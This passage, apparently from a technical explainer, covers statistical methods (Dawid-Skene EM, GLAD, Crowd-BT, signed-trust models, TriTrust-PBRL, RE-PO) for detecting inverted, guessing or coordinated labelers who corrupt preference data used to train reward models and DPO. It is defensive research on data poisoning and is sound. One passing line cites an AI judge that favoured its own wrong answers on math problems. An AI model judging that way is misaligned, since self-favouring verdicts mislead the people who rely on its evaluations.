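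For preference pairs, call the two responses A and B, with the same letters for every labeler. The table for labeler $j$ then reduces to two numbers, the chance $\alpha_j$ that they pick A when A is better and the chance $\beta_j$ that they pick B when B is better. Researchers call this the two-coin model, according to *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014). In the simpler one-coin model, the two numbers are equal, so each labeler has a single accuracy. The two-coin model can represent position bias. If the software always shows A on the left, someone who always clicks left has $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, and their labels carry no information.

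If we knew everyone's accuracy, we could infer the better response from their labels. Suppose Ana and Ben are each right 80% of the time and Carl is right 10% of the time. Ana picks A, while Ben and Carl pick B, so a majority vote gives B. If A is better, the probability of these three labels is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.144. If B is better, it is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.016. If A and B are equally likely to be better before we see the labels, Bayes' rule gives A a probability of 0.144/(0.144 + 0.016) = 0.9. Ana and Ben are equally accurate and disagree, so their labels cancel out, and Carl's vote for B is evidence for A because he is usually wrong.

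### Expectation-maximization, step by step

In practice, we know neither the right answers nor each person's accuracy. We could count each person's mistakes if we had the right answers, and infer the right answers if we had the accuracies. Dawid and Skene used expectation-maximization (EM), which starts from a rough guess at the answers and alternates between these two calculations.

*Learning From Crowds* (Raykar, Yu and colleagues, 2010) gives the steps for two possible answers. Let $l_{ij}$ be 1 if labeler $j$ picks A on pair $i$ and 0 if they pick B, and let $\mu_i$ be the current estimate of the probability that A is better.

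1. Set each $\mu_i$ to the share of labelers who picked A on that pair.

2. Estimate each labeler's accuracy, treating the current probabilities as fractional answers (the maximization step):

$$\alpha_j = \frac{\sum_i \mu_i\, l_{ij}}{\sum_i \mu_i}, \qquad \beta_j = \frac{\sum_i (1-\mu_i)(1-l_{ij})}{\sum_i (1-\mu_i)}$$

The sums cover the pairs that person labeled. The share of pairs on which A is better, $\rho$, is the average of all the $\mu_i$.

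3. Use these accuracies to update the probability for each pair (the expectation step):

$$\mu_i = \frac{\rho\, a_i}{\rho\, a_i + (1-\rho)\, b_i}$$

$$a_i = \prod_j \alpha_j^{\,l_{ij}}(1-\alpha_j)^{1-l_{ij}}, \qquad b_i = \prod_j \beta_j^{\,1-l_{ij}}(1-\beta_j)^{l_{ij}}$$

Here $a_i$ is the probability of the pair's labels if A is better, and $b_i$ is their probability if B is better. In the example above, $a_i$ was 0.144 and $b_i$ was 0.016.

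4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Each round makes the observed labels at least as probable as before, but EM can stop at a solution that is only locally the best, so the result can depend on the starting guess.

The expectation step amounts to a weighted vote. Raykar and colleagues show that the log-odds of A are a constant plus the following weight for each labeler who picked A:

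$$w_j = \log\frac{\alpha_j}{1-\alpha_j} + \log\frac{\beta_j}{1-\beta_j}$$

The weight is 2.8 for a labeler who is right 80% of the time and zero for one who guesses. For a labeler who is right 10% of the time, it is −4.4, so that labeler's vote for A counts as strong evidence for B. The method therefore reverses inverted labels without a separate step.

### One inverted labeler among three

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carl have all labeled the same 100 pairs, and an analyst knows only how they split:

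| How the labelers split | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| All three agree | 10 |
| Ana and Ben against Carl | 58 |
| Ben and Carl against Ana | 16 |
| Ana and Carl against Ben | 16 |

We would expect these counts from labelers with accuracies of 80%, 80% and 10%. To keep the arithmetic short, we use the one-coin model and assume that A and B are each better half the time.

When all three labelers agree, the vote shares give their answer a probability of 1. On the other pairs, the majority's answer gets 2/3 and the dissenter's gets 1/3. A labeler's estimated accuracy is the average probability of the answers they chose. For Carl, this is (10 × 1 + 58 × 1/3 + 32 × 2/3)/100, or 50.7%. For both Ana and Ben, it is 64.7%. At this point Carl looks like he is guessing, partly because his own votes count toward the shares that his labels are compared with.

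The next expectation step gives Ana and Ben more weight. When they agree against Carl, the probability of their answer rises from 67% to 77%. When Carl sides with one of them, the probability of the majority's answer falls from 67% to 51%. With these new probabilities, Carl's estimated accuracy drops to 37.6%, and from then on his votes count in reverse:

| Update | Ana and Ben | Carl |
|---|---|---|
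| 1 | 64.7% | 50.7% |
| 2 | 68.1% | 37.6% |
| 3 | 74.6% | 26.1% |
| 4 | 79.2% | 18.2% |
| 5 | 80.8% | 14.3% |
| Final value | 80% | 10% |

The final answers are right on about 93% of the pairs, compared with 67% for a majority vote. Carl's labels are worth keeping because he is wrong so consistently. If the analyst dropped them and tossed a coin whenever Ana and Ben disagreed, only 80% of the answers would be right.

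### The mirror-image solution

The same table would be equally likely if Ana and Ben were right 20% of the time, Carl were right 90% of the time, and every true answer were the opposite of the one EM found.

If we swap the true answer on every pair and replace each $\alpha_j$ with $1-\beta_j$, each $\beta_j$ with $1-\alpha_j$, and $\rho$ with $1-\rho$, then $a_i$ and $b_i$ trade places. The probability of the labels on a pair is $\rho a_i + (1-\rho) b_i$, so the swap reverses the order of the two terms and leaves the probability unchanged. This is the sign ambiguity, and more labels of the same kind can't remove it.

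We can also see it in the agreement rates. Let $t_j = \alpha_j + \beta_j - 1$, which is 0.6 for Ana and Ben and −0.8 for Carl. If errors are independent and each labeler is as accurate when A is better as when B is better ($\alpha_j = \beta_j$), then for any two labelers $j$ and $k$:

$$2 \times (\text{agreement rate}) - 1 = t_j\, t_k$$

Ana and Ben agree on 68 of the 100 pairs, so their product is 0.36. Carl agrees with each of them on 26 pairs, so both of his products are −0.48. Multiplying Carl's two products and dividing by Ana and Ben's gives $t^2 = 0.64$ for Carl, and the same method gives 0.36 for Ana. So Carl's value is 0.8 or −0.8, and Ana's is 0.6 or −0.6. Because the product of Carl's and Ana's values is negative, one of them is inverted relative to the other, but agreement rates don't show which.

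In *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013), Parisi, Strino and colleagues proved a more general result for any number of labelers. It uses covariances, which measure how two labelers' answers vary together, and holds even when $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ differ. They resolve the ambiguity by assuming that most labelers do better than chance. When EM starts from vote shares, it relies on the slightly different assumption that labelers do better than chance on average.

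The two assumptions can conflict. Suppose three people are right 60% of the time and two are right 10% of the time. Most of the group is reliable, but the average accuracy is only 40%, and a majority vote of all five would be right only 30% of the time. Starting from that vote, EM moves toward the mirror-image solution, in which the two inverted labelers appear to be 90% accurate. An analyst who assumed that most labelers were reliable would notice that three of the five had come out below chance and switch to the other solution, but one who relied on average accuracy would keep the wrong solution.

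A few gold questions can replace both assumptions, because they are only needed to choose between two versions of the whole dataset. With Ana, Ben and Carl, the correct version gives the right answer on 93% of pairs, so it would get at least three of five randomly chosen gold questions right 99.7% of the time. Testing a single labeler for inversion takes many more gold questions. Raykar and Yu explain that the known answers can also be used directly in EM by fixing $\mu_i$ at 0 or 1 for those pairs.

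### What later methods add

*Learning From Crowds* also trains a classifier that predicts the right answer from features of the item, such as measurements taken from a mammogram. The classifier's prediction replaces $\rho$, so the labels on one item affect the estimates for items with similar features. For preference data, a reward model could serve as the classifier. The researchers simulated radiologists who ranged from experts to novices, all of them better than chance, so the results don't show how well the method handles inversion.

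Raykar and Yu's algorithm removes labelers whose spammer score, $t_j^2$ in the notation used here, is near zero, and re-estimates the answers from the rest. It therefore keeps consistently inverted labelers. In a simulation with five good labelers and up to 100 guessers, the algorithm detected almost 90% of the guessers, while a simple cutoff applied to ordinary EM estimates detected about 40%. This simulation had no inverted labelers either. When each person labeled only a few items, the inferred answers were about as accurate as those from ordinary EM or a majority vote, so the extra modeling may help little on sparse data.

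Ipeirotis and colleagues (2010) also separated correctable bias from useless labels. Raykar and Yu describe their method as using each worker's estimated error table to convert that worker's labels into probabilities of the true answer. For Carl, a label of A would become a 90% probability of B. Any label from a guesser would become a 50% probability for each answer.

Some pairs are harder than others, which the original model ignores. GLAD, which Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009), in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, introduced for labeling images, gives each labeler an expertise $e_j$ and each item an easiness $d_i$:

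$$P(\text{labeler } j \text{ is right on item } i) = \sigma(e_j\, d_i)$$

Expertise, like the trust values described earlier, is negative for a labeler who consistently reverses the answers. On an item with $d_i = 1$, a labeler with expertise 2 is right 88% of the time and one with expertise −2 is right 12% of the time. On a hard item with $d_i = 0.1$, they are right 55% and 45% of the time.

Whitehill and colleagues also give expertise a prior with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, so a labeler has about a 16% chance of being inverted. This favors the solution in which most labelers are reliable. However, easiness is always positive, so the model can't give a labeler with positive expertise less than a 50% chance of being right on any item. GLAD therefore can't represent pairs on which a fluent wrong answer misleads most good labelers.

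Karger, Oh and Shah (2011) replaced EM with an algorithm that alternates between weighting labelers and inferring answers, and that allows negative weights. It calculates each labeler's weight by comparing their labels with answers inferred from everyone else's labels. This would have helped with Carl, whose own votes made him look like a guesser in the first update. When he is compared only with Ana and Ben, he agrees on 26% of pairs.

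Spectral methods start from the covariance between each pair of labelers' answers. Parisi and colleagues use these covariances to extract the $t_j$ values, up to a common scale and sign, and then use those values as voting weights. Suppose the weights are 0.6 for Ana and Ben and −0.8 for Carl. If only Ana picks A, the weighted vote is 0.6 − 0.6 + 0.8 = 0.8, so the answer is A, as before. They found that this vote was usually a better starting point for EM than a simple majority. Spectral EM, a 2014 method by Yuchen Zhang and colleagues, also combines the two approaches.

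*Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman, 2017) makes no assumption about how adversaries behave. A fixed error table can't represent, for example, a worker who labels the first few tasks carefully and then guesses. The paper's simpler algorithm penalizes disagreement. On each task with conflicting labels, the workers who gave the same label share one penalty point, so a lone dissenter receives a full point and each member of a majority of four receives a quarter. On the 100 pairs above, Carl would collect 74 points, and Ana and Ben 53 each. An analyst can then remove the workers with the highest average penalties. The method assumes an honest majority, and removing workers discards inverted labels that could have been reversed.

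Newer models give each labeler a signed reliability while also scoring the responses, as in *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026).

### Tests with inverted labelers

Whitehill and colleagues tested GLAD on 3,572 labels from 20 crowd workers, who judged whether the smiles in 160 photos showed real enjoyment. Two certified experts supplied the reference answers. On the original labels, GLAD matched the experts on 78.1% of photos and a majority vote on 71.9%. The researchers then added as many as 750 artificial labels that tended to be the opposite of the right answer. At 750, these would make up about 17% of all labels. GLAD identified the inverted labelers and reversed their labels, while the accuracy of the majority vote fell steeply.

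They also ran simulations in which 4 to 20 labelers each labeled 2,000 images. They drew the labelers' expertise from the distribution that GLAD assumes, so about one labeler in six was inverted. GLAD made fewer errors than a majority vote, especially with few labelers. The test favored GLAD because the simulated labelers fit the model exactly.

Jagabathula and colleagues used five real crowdsourcing datasets without adding artificial adversaries. Removing up to ten workers with high penalties improved accuracy by 9.8% on average across six ways of combining labels. One of the six was EM with the two-coin model, which can reverse a consistently inverted worker's labels without removing anyone. The gains suggest that at least some of the removed workers behaved in ways that standard models don't describe, but they don't show how many, if any, were inverting their labels.

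The hardest tests involve adversaries who coordinate. Traganitis and Giannakis (2021), in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, simulated 60 labelers and 5,000 items, each with three possible answers. The adversaries all gave the same wrong answer on half of the items and the right answer on the rest. As the share of adversaries grew, the accuracy of Dawid–Skene fell quickly to about 50%, which matches the adversaries' own accuracy. The accuracy of majority voting fell more gradually.

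They then replaced some of the workers in six real datasets with adversaries who agreed on a wrong answer for 90% of items. In the three datasets with two possible answers, these adversaries were right 10% of the time, like Carl, but they all made the same mistakes. Dawid–Skene lost accuracy after very few workers had been replaced.

The adversaries also labeled more items than most workers. In one dataset, workers judged whether one sentence follows from another. The 164 original workers labeled an average of 49 of the 800 items, while each adversary labeled about 240. If 20% of the workers were adversaries, they would have supplied about 54% of the labels. Honest workers can therefore outnumber adversaries but supply fewer labels. The same could happen in preference data if a few contractors do most of the labeling.

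In every test known to include inverted labelers, the researchers had created them. The results show that these methods can reverse the labels of an inverted labeler whose errors fit the model, but they don't show how often the methods would find one in real preference data.

### When labelers copy the same source

In the Dawid–Skene model, labelers agree often only because their labels depend on the true answer. If several people copy a chatbot, the method can therefore output the chatbot's answers as the true ones.

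Three independent labelers who are each right 90% of the time all agree on 73% of pairs, and the chance that they agree on 100 pairs in a row is about 2 in 100 trillion. Three people who copy the same chatbot's labels will agree every time. Because the Dawid–Skene method treats labelers' errors as independent, it can only fit this perfect agreement by estimating that all three are almost always right.

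Even two copiers can make the one-coin version of EM less accurate than a majority vote. In the earlier case, two of the five labelers copy the chatbot, and everyone, including the chatbot, is right 90% of the time. A majority vote is still right on about 97% of pairs. On a large dataset, EM first estimates the copiers' accuracy at 89% and the others' at 86%. It therefore gives the copiers more weight, which moves the inferred answers closer to theirs and raises their estimated accuracy again. Eventually the estimates reach nearly 100% for the copiers and 82% for the others, and EM adopts the chatbot's answer on every pair, so it is right only 90% of the time.

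Careful people can also look inverted. If most labelers on every pair copy the same chatbot, the method rates everyone else by how often they agree with it. The table shows the rating of an independent person who is actually right 90% of the time:

| Chatbot's accuracy | Independent person's rating |
|---|---|
| 90% | 82% |
| 60% | 58% |
| 14% | 21% |

The last row uses the most favorable figure for the AI judge described earlier, on math problems where it preferred its own wrong answers. On a dataset made up of such pairs, the method would reverse the careful person's correct labels. On a mixed dataset, the careful person's rating would usually stay above 50% because it covers all their pairs. But the copiers would still outvote them on the pairs where the chatbot was wrong.

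A shared bias has a similar effect even if nobody copies. Suppose one pair in five contains a fluent wrong answer. Ordinary labelers are right on 90% of normal pairs but only 20% of these, or 76% overall. A careful labeler is right on 95% of both kinds. If the method infers the correct answer on normal pairs but the majority's wrong answer on the others, it estimates the ordinary labelers' accuracy at 88% and the careful labeler's at 77%.

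Raykar and colleagues acknowledge that independence doesn't hold in general. For example, almost all radiologists recognize an advanced cancer. Such agreement is relatively harmless when the labelers are right, as they are here, but it does damage when they make the same mistake.

### Detecting copied or coordinated labels

Copying shows up in the agreement rates. In the example with two copiers, the copiers agree with each other on 100% of pairs, while any other two people agree on 82%. An accuracy of 90% for each person explains the 82% rates, but it predicts that the copiers would also agree on only 82%.

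Parisi and colleagues proved a general form of this. They use the term "cartel" for a group of labelers that aims at its own target instead of the truth. When errors are independent, one number per labeler can reproduce all the covariances between different labelers, but a cartel requires a second set of numbers. An analyst can therefore check whether a single set fits the data before trusting the estimated accuracies. Their proposed voting weights withstand a cartel only if it is small enough.

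Traganitis and Giannakis cluster labelers into those whose agreement rates fit the independent model and those whose rates don't. Clustering can't show which group is honest, so the analyst must either assume the larger one is or identify one trustworthy labeler. The method then combines the suspect group's answers into a single label per item and treats these labels as coming from one extra labeler. Copied answers no longer count several times, and Dawid–Skene can reverse the combined label if it is consistently wrong.

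The method worked especially well when one labeler was known to be trustworthy, staying accurate on the real datasets even when adversaries outnumbered honest workers. For preference data, that labeler could be an employee who labels some of the same pairs as the contractors. However, the method's theory requires at least five honest labelers when there are two possible answers. The method also put everyone in one group when adversaries imitated honest workers and coordinated on only a small share of items. People who consult a chatbot only on difficult pairs might go undetected in the same way.

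No method that uses only the labels can defeat every adversary. Jagabathula and colleagues proved that sophisticated adversaries can make themselves indistinguishable from an equal number of honest workers, even when the honest workers are always right. An analyst can then do no better than guess on the tasks the adversaries target.

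## Can such labelers be found when each pair is labeled only once?

Such labelers can be found, at least in simulations, if the dataset records who gave each label and different people's pairs resemble one another. The Dawid–Skene method compares labelers on the pairs they have in common. When they have none, each person's labels can be compared with a reward model's predictions instead. The model learns from everyone's labels what better responses look like, and its scores predict how a reliable person would label each pair. Someone whose labels regularly contradict those predictions may be inverting their labels. No published study seems to have confirmed an inverted labeler in real preference data this way.

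### How a scoring model links labelers

The simplest case is a fixed set of items that appear in many comparisons. Suppose Ana prefers essay A to B and B to C. Her labels imply that A is better than C. If Carl compares only A with C and picks C, he contradicts her, although they never labeled the same pair. One contradiction is weak evidence, but hundreds can show that Carl's labels tend to be the opposite of everyone else's.

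Chatbot responses rarely appear in more than a few comparisons, so most preference data contains few such chains. A reward model instead links labelers through the content of the responses. If it learns from other people's labels that answers with invented citations are worse, it will also give a low score to such an answer in one of Carl's pairs. The link is weak when the pairs have little in common. If Carl labels all the legal questions, other people's labels may be little help in checking his.

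The reward model acts here like another labeler of limited accuracy. Suppose it picks the better response on 75% of pairs and its errors are independent of the labelers'. A labeler who is right 90% of the time will agree with it on 70% of pairs, a guesser on 50%, and an inverted labeler who is right 10% of the time on 30%. On gold questions, the inverted labeler would score 10% instead of 30% and be easier to tell from a guesser. Among 1,000 people who guess on 20 pairs each, about 58 would agree with the model on six (30%) or fewer. With 100 pairs each, probably none would agree with it on 30 or fewer.

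The methods below estimate the scores and the labelers' reliability together. If an analyst trained the reward model first and checked the labelers afterward, the inverted labels would already have weakened the model.

### Two formulas for an unreliable labeler

Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, introduced Crowd-BT, which adds one number per labeler to the Bradley–Terry model. Let $\Delta$ be the margin between responses $i$ and $j$, and let $q_k$ be the chance that labeler $k$ reports their judgment correctly. Then the chance that they choose $i$ is:

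$$P_k(i \succ j) = q_k\,\sigma(\Delta) + (1-q_k)\,\sigma(-\Delta)$$

This formula is called a correctness channel. It describes a labeler who judges pairs as well as anyone else but reports the opposite answer a fixed share of the time, for example by clicking the wrong button.

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models*, proposed a different formula, the heterogeneous Bradley–Terry model:

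$$P_k(i \succ j) = \sigma(\alpha_k \Delta)$$

Here each labeler perceives the quality of a response with random noise, and a larger $\alpha_k$, the labeler's signed trust, means less noise. An adversary perceives the quality scale in reverse, which is equivalent to a negative $\alpha_k$.

For a margin of 2, the formulas give these chances of choosing the higher-scoring response:

| Labeler | Correctness channel | Signed trust |
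|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 80% ($q = 0.9$) | 88% ($\alpha = 1$) |
| Guessing | 50% ($q = 0.5$) | 50% ($\alpha = 0$) |
| Inverted | 20% ($q = 0.1$) | 12% ($\alpha = -1$) |

The two formulas are identical at every margin when $q$ is 1, 0.5 or 0 and $\alpha$ is 1, 0 or −1, respectively. Between these values, they differ most on clear pairs. At a margin of 2, a labeler with a signed trust of −0.71 and one with $q = 0.1$ both choose the better response 20% of the time. At a margin of 6, the first chooses it only 1.4% of the time, while the second still chooses it 10% of the time. The correctness channel therefore suits people who make mistakes at a constant rate, and signed trust suits people who make more mistakes on close pairs.

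Jin and colleagues prefer signed trust because errors in the Bradley–Terry model already come from noise in how people perceive quality, so a less careful labeler should have more of that noise. Their formula also extends naturally to rankings of more than two responses, like those the InstructGPT contractors gave.

Neither formula removes the sign ambiguity. Signed trust has an ambiguity of scale too, since doubling every score and halving every $\alpha$ changes nothing.

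### Tests on items that recur

Jin and colleagues simulated nine labelers, three of them inverted, who compared 20 items. They measured success with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the estimated order is entirely correct and −1 if it is entirely reversed. In one setting with plenty of data, the ordinary Bradley–Terry model scored 0.66, while Crowd-BT and signed trust, which also model the labelers, scored 0.931 and 0.932.

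Sparse data made it less certain that the ranking would come out in the right direction. In one setting, where each labeler made about 76 comparisons, Crowd-BT and signed trust both scored about 0.80 without inverted labelers. With three inverted labelers, both averaged about 0.71, and their standard deviation rose from about 0.05 to more than 0.35. We would expect these figures if about 5 or 6 of the 100 runs had reversed the order and the rest had gone as well as before. The algorithm starts with equal trust in every labeler, so the majority sets the direction, and in a small sample noise can hide the majority's signal.

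Shejole and colleagues estimate signed trust with an expectation-maximization algorithm called BoRaEM. The logistic function makes the estimates hard to calculate directly, so the algorithm introduces an auxiliary variable for each label that turns the problem into a series of simpler, quadratic ones. For label $i$, let $d_i$ be the chosen item's current score minus the rejected item's. The algorithm repeats these calculations:

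1. Give each label a weight, where $z_i = \alpha_k d_i$ for the labeler $k$ who gave it:

$$\kappa_i = \frac{\tanh(z_i/2)}{2 z_i}$$

The weight is 1/4 when $z_i$ is zero and shrinks as $z_i$ moves away from zero in either direction.

2. Update each labeler's trust, summing over the labels that person gave:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{\sum_i d_i}{2\sum_i \kappa_i d_i^2}$$

3. Update the scores by solving a set of linear equations. Being chosen raises an item's score if the labeler's trust is positive and lowers it if the trust is negative.

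For example, suppose someone gave ten labels on pairs whose scores differ by one point, and eight of the labels contradict the scores. The sum of the $d_i$ is 2 − 8 = −6. With every weight at 1/4, the trust is −6/5 = −1.2. If the scores stay fixed, repeating the calculation brings it to −1.39, and $\sigma(-1.39)$ is 0.2, the share of labels that agree with the scores. BoRaEM also adds a term that pulls each estimate toward zero, which would change the trust in this example to about −0.90. The pull is strongest for people with few labels, so the algorithm won't assign someone a strongly negative trust from just two or three contradictory labels.

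Shejole and colleagues prove that, under restrictive conditions, the calculation in each round comes close to the best possible answer. One condition is that every score lies within 0.1 of zero, so the best item would beat the worst at most 55% of the time.

They tested BoRaEM on two real datasets:

| | Faces | Reading passages |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Pick the older person | Pick the harder text |
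| Items | 9,150 | 472 |
| Workers | 4,091 | 624 |
| Comparisons | 250,249 | 11,763 |
| Accuracy, Bradley–Terry | 79.0% | 68.0% |
| Accuracy, Crowd-BT | 79.2% | 70.0% |
| Accuracy, BoRaEM | 79.2% | 69.6% |

Modeling the workers barely improved accuracy, the share of item pairs put in the right order, on the faces, perhaps because the dataset's creators had already removed workers who failed on pairs with a large age gap. On the passages, it improved accuracy by up to two percentage points. BoRaEM's main practical advantage was speed. It took about 7 seconds on the faces, compared with 138 for Crowd-BT.

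The differences grew when Shejole and colleagues added artificial workers to the face data. Some chose at random, some always chose the same side, and some inverted the right answer. Each made about as many comparisons as a real worker, and together they made up at most 44% of the workforce. BoRaEM and the models by Jin and colleagues held up best, followed by Crowd-BT, while the ordinary Bradley–Terry model deteriorated sharply.

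In fully simulated data, Shejole and colleagues drew each worker's trust uniformly from −1 to 1, so about half the workers were inverted. The methods that estimate trust still did well, which is surprising because starting values that favor the majority can't reliably lead to the right direction when there is no majority. The researchers also report that starting every worker at a negative trust gave the same performance as starting at the matching positive value, although the sign ambiguity implies that it should reverse the ranking. They may have corrected the direction before measuring performance. If so, these tests show that the methods can separate two opposed groups of workers, but not that they can identify which group is right.

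Estimating how much to trust each worker can also make results worse. When Shejole and colleagues simulated workers who never inverted their labels and gave each worker only a few comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model did better than BoRaEM or Crowd-BT. With so little data, estimating the extra parameters added more error than it removed.

### Learning trust and a neural reward model together

The methods described so far give each item its own score, so they can't score a new response. Hosseini and colleagues' TriTrust-PBRL combines signed trust with a neural reward model, which can score new responses. PBRL stands for preference-based reinforcement learning, in which a simulated robot learns from comparisons between clips of its behavior.

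Training lowers a loss $\mathcal{L}$ that is large when the model gives the observed labels a low probability. Let $y_i$ be 1 if the labeler preferred the first clip of pair $i$ and 0 if they preferred the second, and let $\Delta_i$ be the first clip's score minus the second's. The gradient of the loss with respect to labeler $k$'s trust is:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \alpha_k} = \sum_i \big[\sigma(\alpha_k \Delta_i) - y_i\big]\,\Delta_i$$

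Training moves a labeler's trust in the opposite direction to the gradient. Suppose the trust is zero and the first clip scores two points higher than the second. A label for the first clip adds (0.5 − 1) × 2 = −1 to the gradient, which raises the trust, and a label for the second adds +1, which lowers it. On such pairs, the labels of someone who is right 80% of the time push the trust up by an average of 0.6 per label, and those of someone who is right 20% of the time push it down by the same amount. If the scores stay fixed, the trust settles at 0.69 for the first labeler and −0.69 for the second. A guesser's labels cancel out on average when the trust is zero, and they push it back toward zero if it drifts away.

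This works only if the reward model's scores already rank responses in the right order. If the model has learned the reverse order, the same gradient raises the trust of inverted labelers and lowers that of reliable ones. Because the reward model and the trust values are learned together, an early reversal reinforces itself.

Hosseini and colleagues address this by starting with every score at zero and equal trust in all labelers. The gradient for the trust is then zero, because every $\Delta_i$ is zero, but the reward model can already learn. Its first step is an ordinary Bradley–Terry update in which every label counts equally, so the majority sets the direction. As the margins grow, the trust values begin to separate. If the model starts with large random scores, those scores favor an arbitrary direction before any label affects them, and the trust values may lock it in.

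The method also rescales the trust values so that the largest absolute value is 1, and it weights each person's labels by the absolute value of their trust. An inverted labeler with a trust of −0.8 therefore influences the reward model as much as a reliable one with 0.8, while a labeler with a trust near zero has little influence. In a test with two reliable labelers, two guessers and one inverted labeler, a simulated walker scored about 950 with the full method but leveled off at about 550 without these weights, because the guessers influenced the reward model too much.

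### Why the theory needs overlapping comparisons

Hosseini and colleagues prove that, under two conditions, the labels determine both the scores and the trust values almost completely. Chains of comparisons must connect all the clips, and chains of shared comparisons must connect all the labelers whose trust isn't zero. Two labelers count as directly connected if they have judged the same pair and its clips differ in quality. Any two solutions that predict the same label probabilities must then be related as follows:

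$$R'(\tau) = a\,R(\tau) + b, \qquad \alpha'_k = \alpha_k / a$$

$R(\tau)$ is the score of clip $\tau$, $b$ is any constant, and $a$ is any nonzero constant. Adding $b$ to every score does not change the margins. Rescaling the largest trust to 1 or −1 leaves only $a = 1$ and $a = -1$, so the only uncertainty left that matters is the overall direction. A single trustworthy labeler would be enough to determine it.

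Suppose every response has its own score, and Ana and Carl label separate responses. We could reverse the signs of Carl's trust and of all the scores in his pairs, leave Ana's unchanged, and fit the labels equally well. Each isolated labeler adds another such sign ambiguity, so without overlap, knowing that Ana is reliable wouldn't help us judge whether Carl is.

The theorem therefore doesn't cover datasets in which each pair has only one label, or the robot experiments by Hosseini and colleagues, which rely on the shared reward model instead. A network that scores responses by their content can't easily reverse its scores on Carl's pairs while keeping them on similar pairs of Ana's. The strength of this constraint depends on the network and on how similar the pairs are. Hosseini and colleagues describe it as an aid to training, not a guarantee. A developer with the budget for some extra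 labels could assign each of a small share of pairs to two labelers, which would meet the theorem's condition on labelers if the shared pairs connect everyone.

### Simulated crowds

All the labels in the experiments by Hosseini and colleagues came from simulated labelers. In the simplest tests, four labelers each judged 256 pairs that nobody else saw. The reliable ones followed the Bradley–Terry model and by its formula would have been right only about 72% of the time, because many pairs were close. This table shows how often the learned scores pointed the right way in 200 runs:

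| Labelers | Scores start at zero | Large random start |
|---|---|---|
| Three reliable, one guessing | 100% | 18% |
| Three reliable, one inverted | 100% | 36% |
| One reliable, three inverted | 0% | 62.5% |

With three reliable labelers and one inverted, the average trust was about 0.84 for the reliable ones and −0.84 for the inverted one. With one reliable labeler and three inverted, the method always learned the wrong direction. Starting with small random scores, comparable to those of an ordinary untrained network, worked almost as well as starting with scores of exactly zero.

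Hosseini and colleagues then tried every mixture of reliable, guessing and inverted labelers in a group of ten. When reliable labelers outnumbered inverted ones, the method found the right direction in about 99% of runs. With equal numbers it did about as well as chance, and when inverted labelers outnumbered reliable ones it failed. Guessers made little difference except when the other two groups were nearly equal in size.

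In these tests, every labeler gave the same number of labels, so a few prolific inverted labelers couldn't outweigh a reliable majority. The simulations were also favorable because the learner used the same kind of formula that generated the true scores.

The method handles part-time adversaries differently. Hosseini and colleagues simulated a labeler who inverted the right answer with a probability of 50% on each pair and otherwise answered reliably. The labeler's trust settled near zero, so the method mostly ignored their labels. At a probability of 25%, it ended slightly positive. The direction of the scores was right in every run.

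A single trust value per person can only represent that person's overall tendency. If someone inverts their labels only on medical questions, the pattern is predictable, but a single value can't represent it. Hosseini and colleagues leave trust that varies with the situation to future work.

### Simulated robots

For the main robot experiments, Hosseini and colleagues used three reliable labelers and one inverted labeler, who again labeled separate pairs. They built TriTrust-PBRL on PEBBLE, a method that trains a robot from preferences and treats all labels alike. They also compared it with RIME, which filters out labels that look wrong, and MCP, which mixes pairs together to dilute wrong labels.

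In a task where a robot arm sweeps an object into a hole, TriTrust-PBRL succeeded about 85% of the time. RIME succeeded roughly half as often, and PEBBLE and MCP stayed near zero. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded every time. In a running task, TriTrust-PBRL scored about 800, while the best alternative, RIME, scored at most 570. TriTrust-PBRL also did much better than PEBBLE at opening a door.

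A feedback loop may explain why PEBBLE failed even though inverting a quarter of the labels weakens the signal without reversing it. A robot that learns from a poor reward model behaves poorly, and the next comparisons come from that behavior. Chatbot developers who train on a fixed dataset don't face this loop, so one inverted labeler in four might harm their models less.

The methods differed less when a guesser replaced the inverted labeler. RIME and MCP were designed to handle individual wrong labels and don't use labeler IDs, so the tests with an inverted labeler show the value of those IDs more than a flaw in RIME or MCP.

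Hosseini and colleagues used a walking task to test whether an inverted labeler is more useful than a guesser. With two reliable labelers and three guessers, the robot scored 263 after 500 comparisons. When an inverted labeler replaced one of the guessers, the robot scored 533. The inverted labeler helped in three of the four such substitutions they could compare. The advantage had disappeared by 3,000 comparisons, because by then the reliable labelers had supplied enough information on their own. Each result is an average of only five runs.

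On the same task, Hosseini and colleagues replaced signed trust with the correctness channel while keeping the reward network. This version, which they call a Dawid–Skene baseline, learned more slowly, leveled off at about 850 instead of 950, and fell to roughly 700 near the end. The simulated labelers were fully reliable, random or inverted, and both formulas can represent all of these exactly, so the result doesn't show that signed trust describes people better. The difference must come from how the methods trained, including the rescaling and weighting that TriTrust-PBRL adds.

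### Estimating reliability during DPO

RE-PO, the method that Cao and colleagues developed for language models, puts the correctness channel inside DPO. Let $m_i$ be the margin on pair $i$, measured as the recorded winner's score minus the loser's, so that $p_i = \sigma(m_i)$ is the probability the model gives to the recorded label. RE-PO first calculates the probability that the label is correct, given the reliability $q_k$ of the person who gave it:

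$$w_i = \frac{p_i\, q_k}{p_i\, q_k + (1-p_i)(1-q_k)}$$

It then trains the language model on a loss that mixes the recorded label with its opposite:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RE-PO}} = -\sum_i \big[w_i \log p_i + (1-w_i)\log(1-p_i)\big]$$

Each labeler's new reliability is the average of $w_i$ over the labels they gave. In practice, RE-PO updates it after every small batch, moving it a tenth of the way toward the average for that batch.

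The gradient of this loss raises the margin in proportion to $w_i - p_i$, whereas ordinary DPO raises it in proportion to $1 - p_i$. The table shows the size of this push toward the recorded winner:

| Method and reliability | Model contradicts the label ($m = -2$) | Model agrees with the label ($m = 2$) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.88 | 0.12 |
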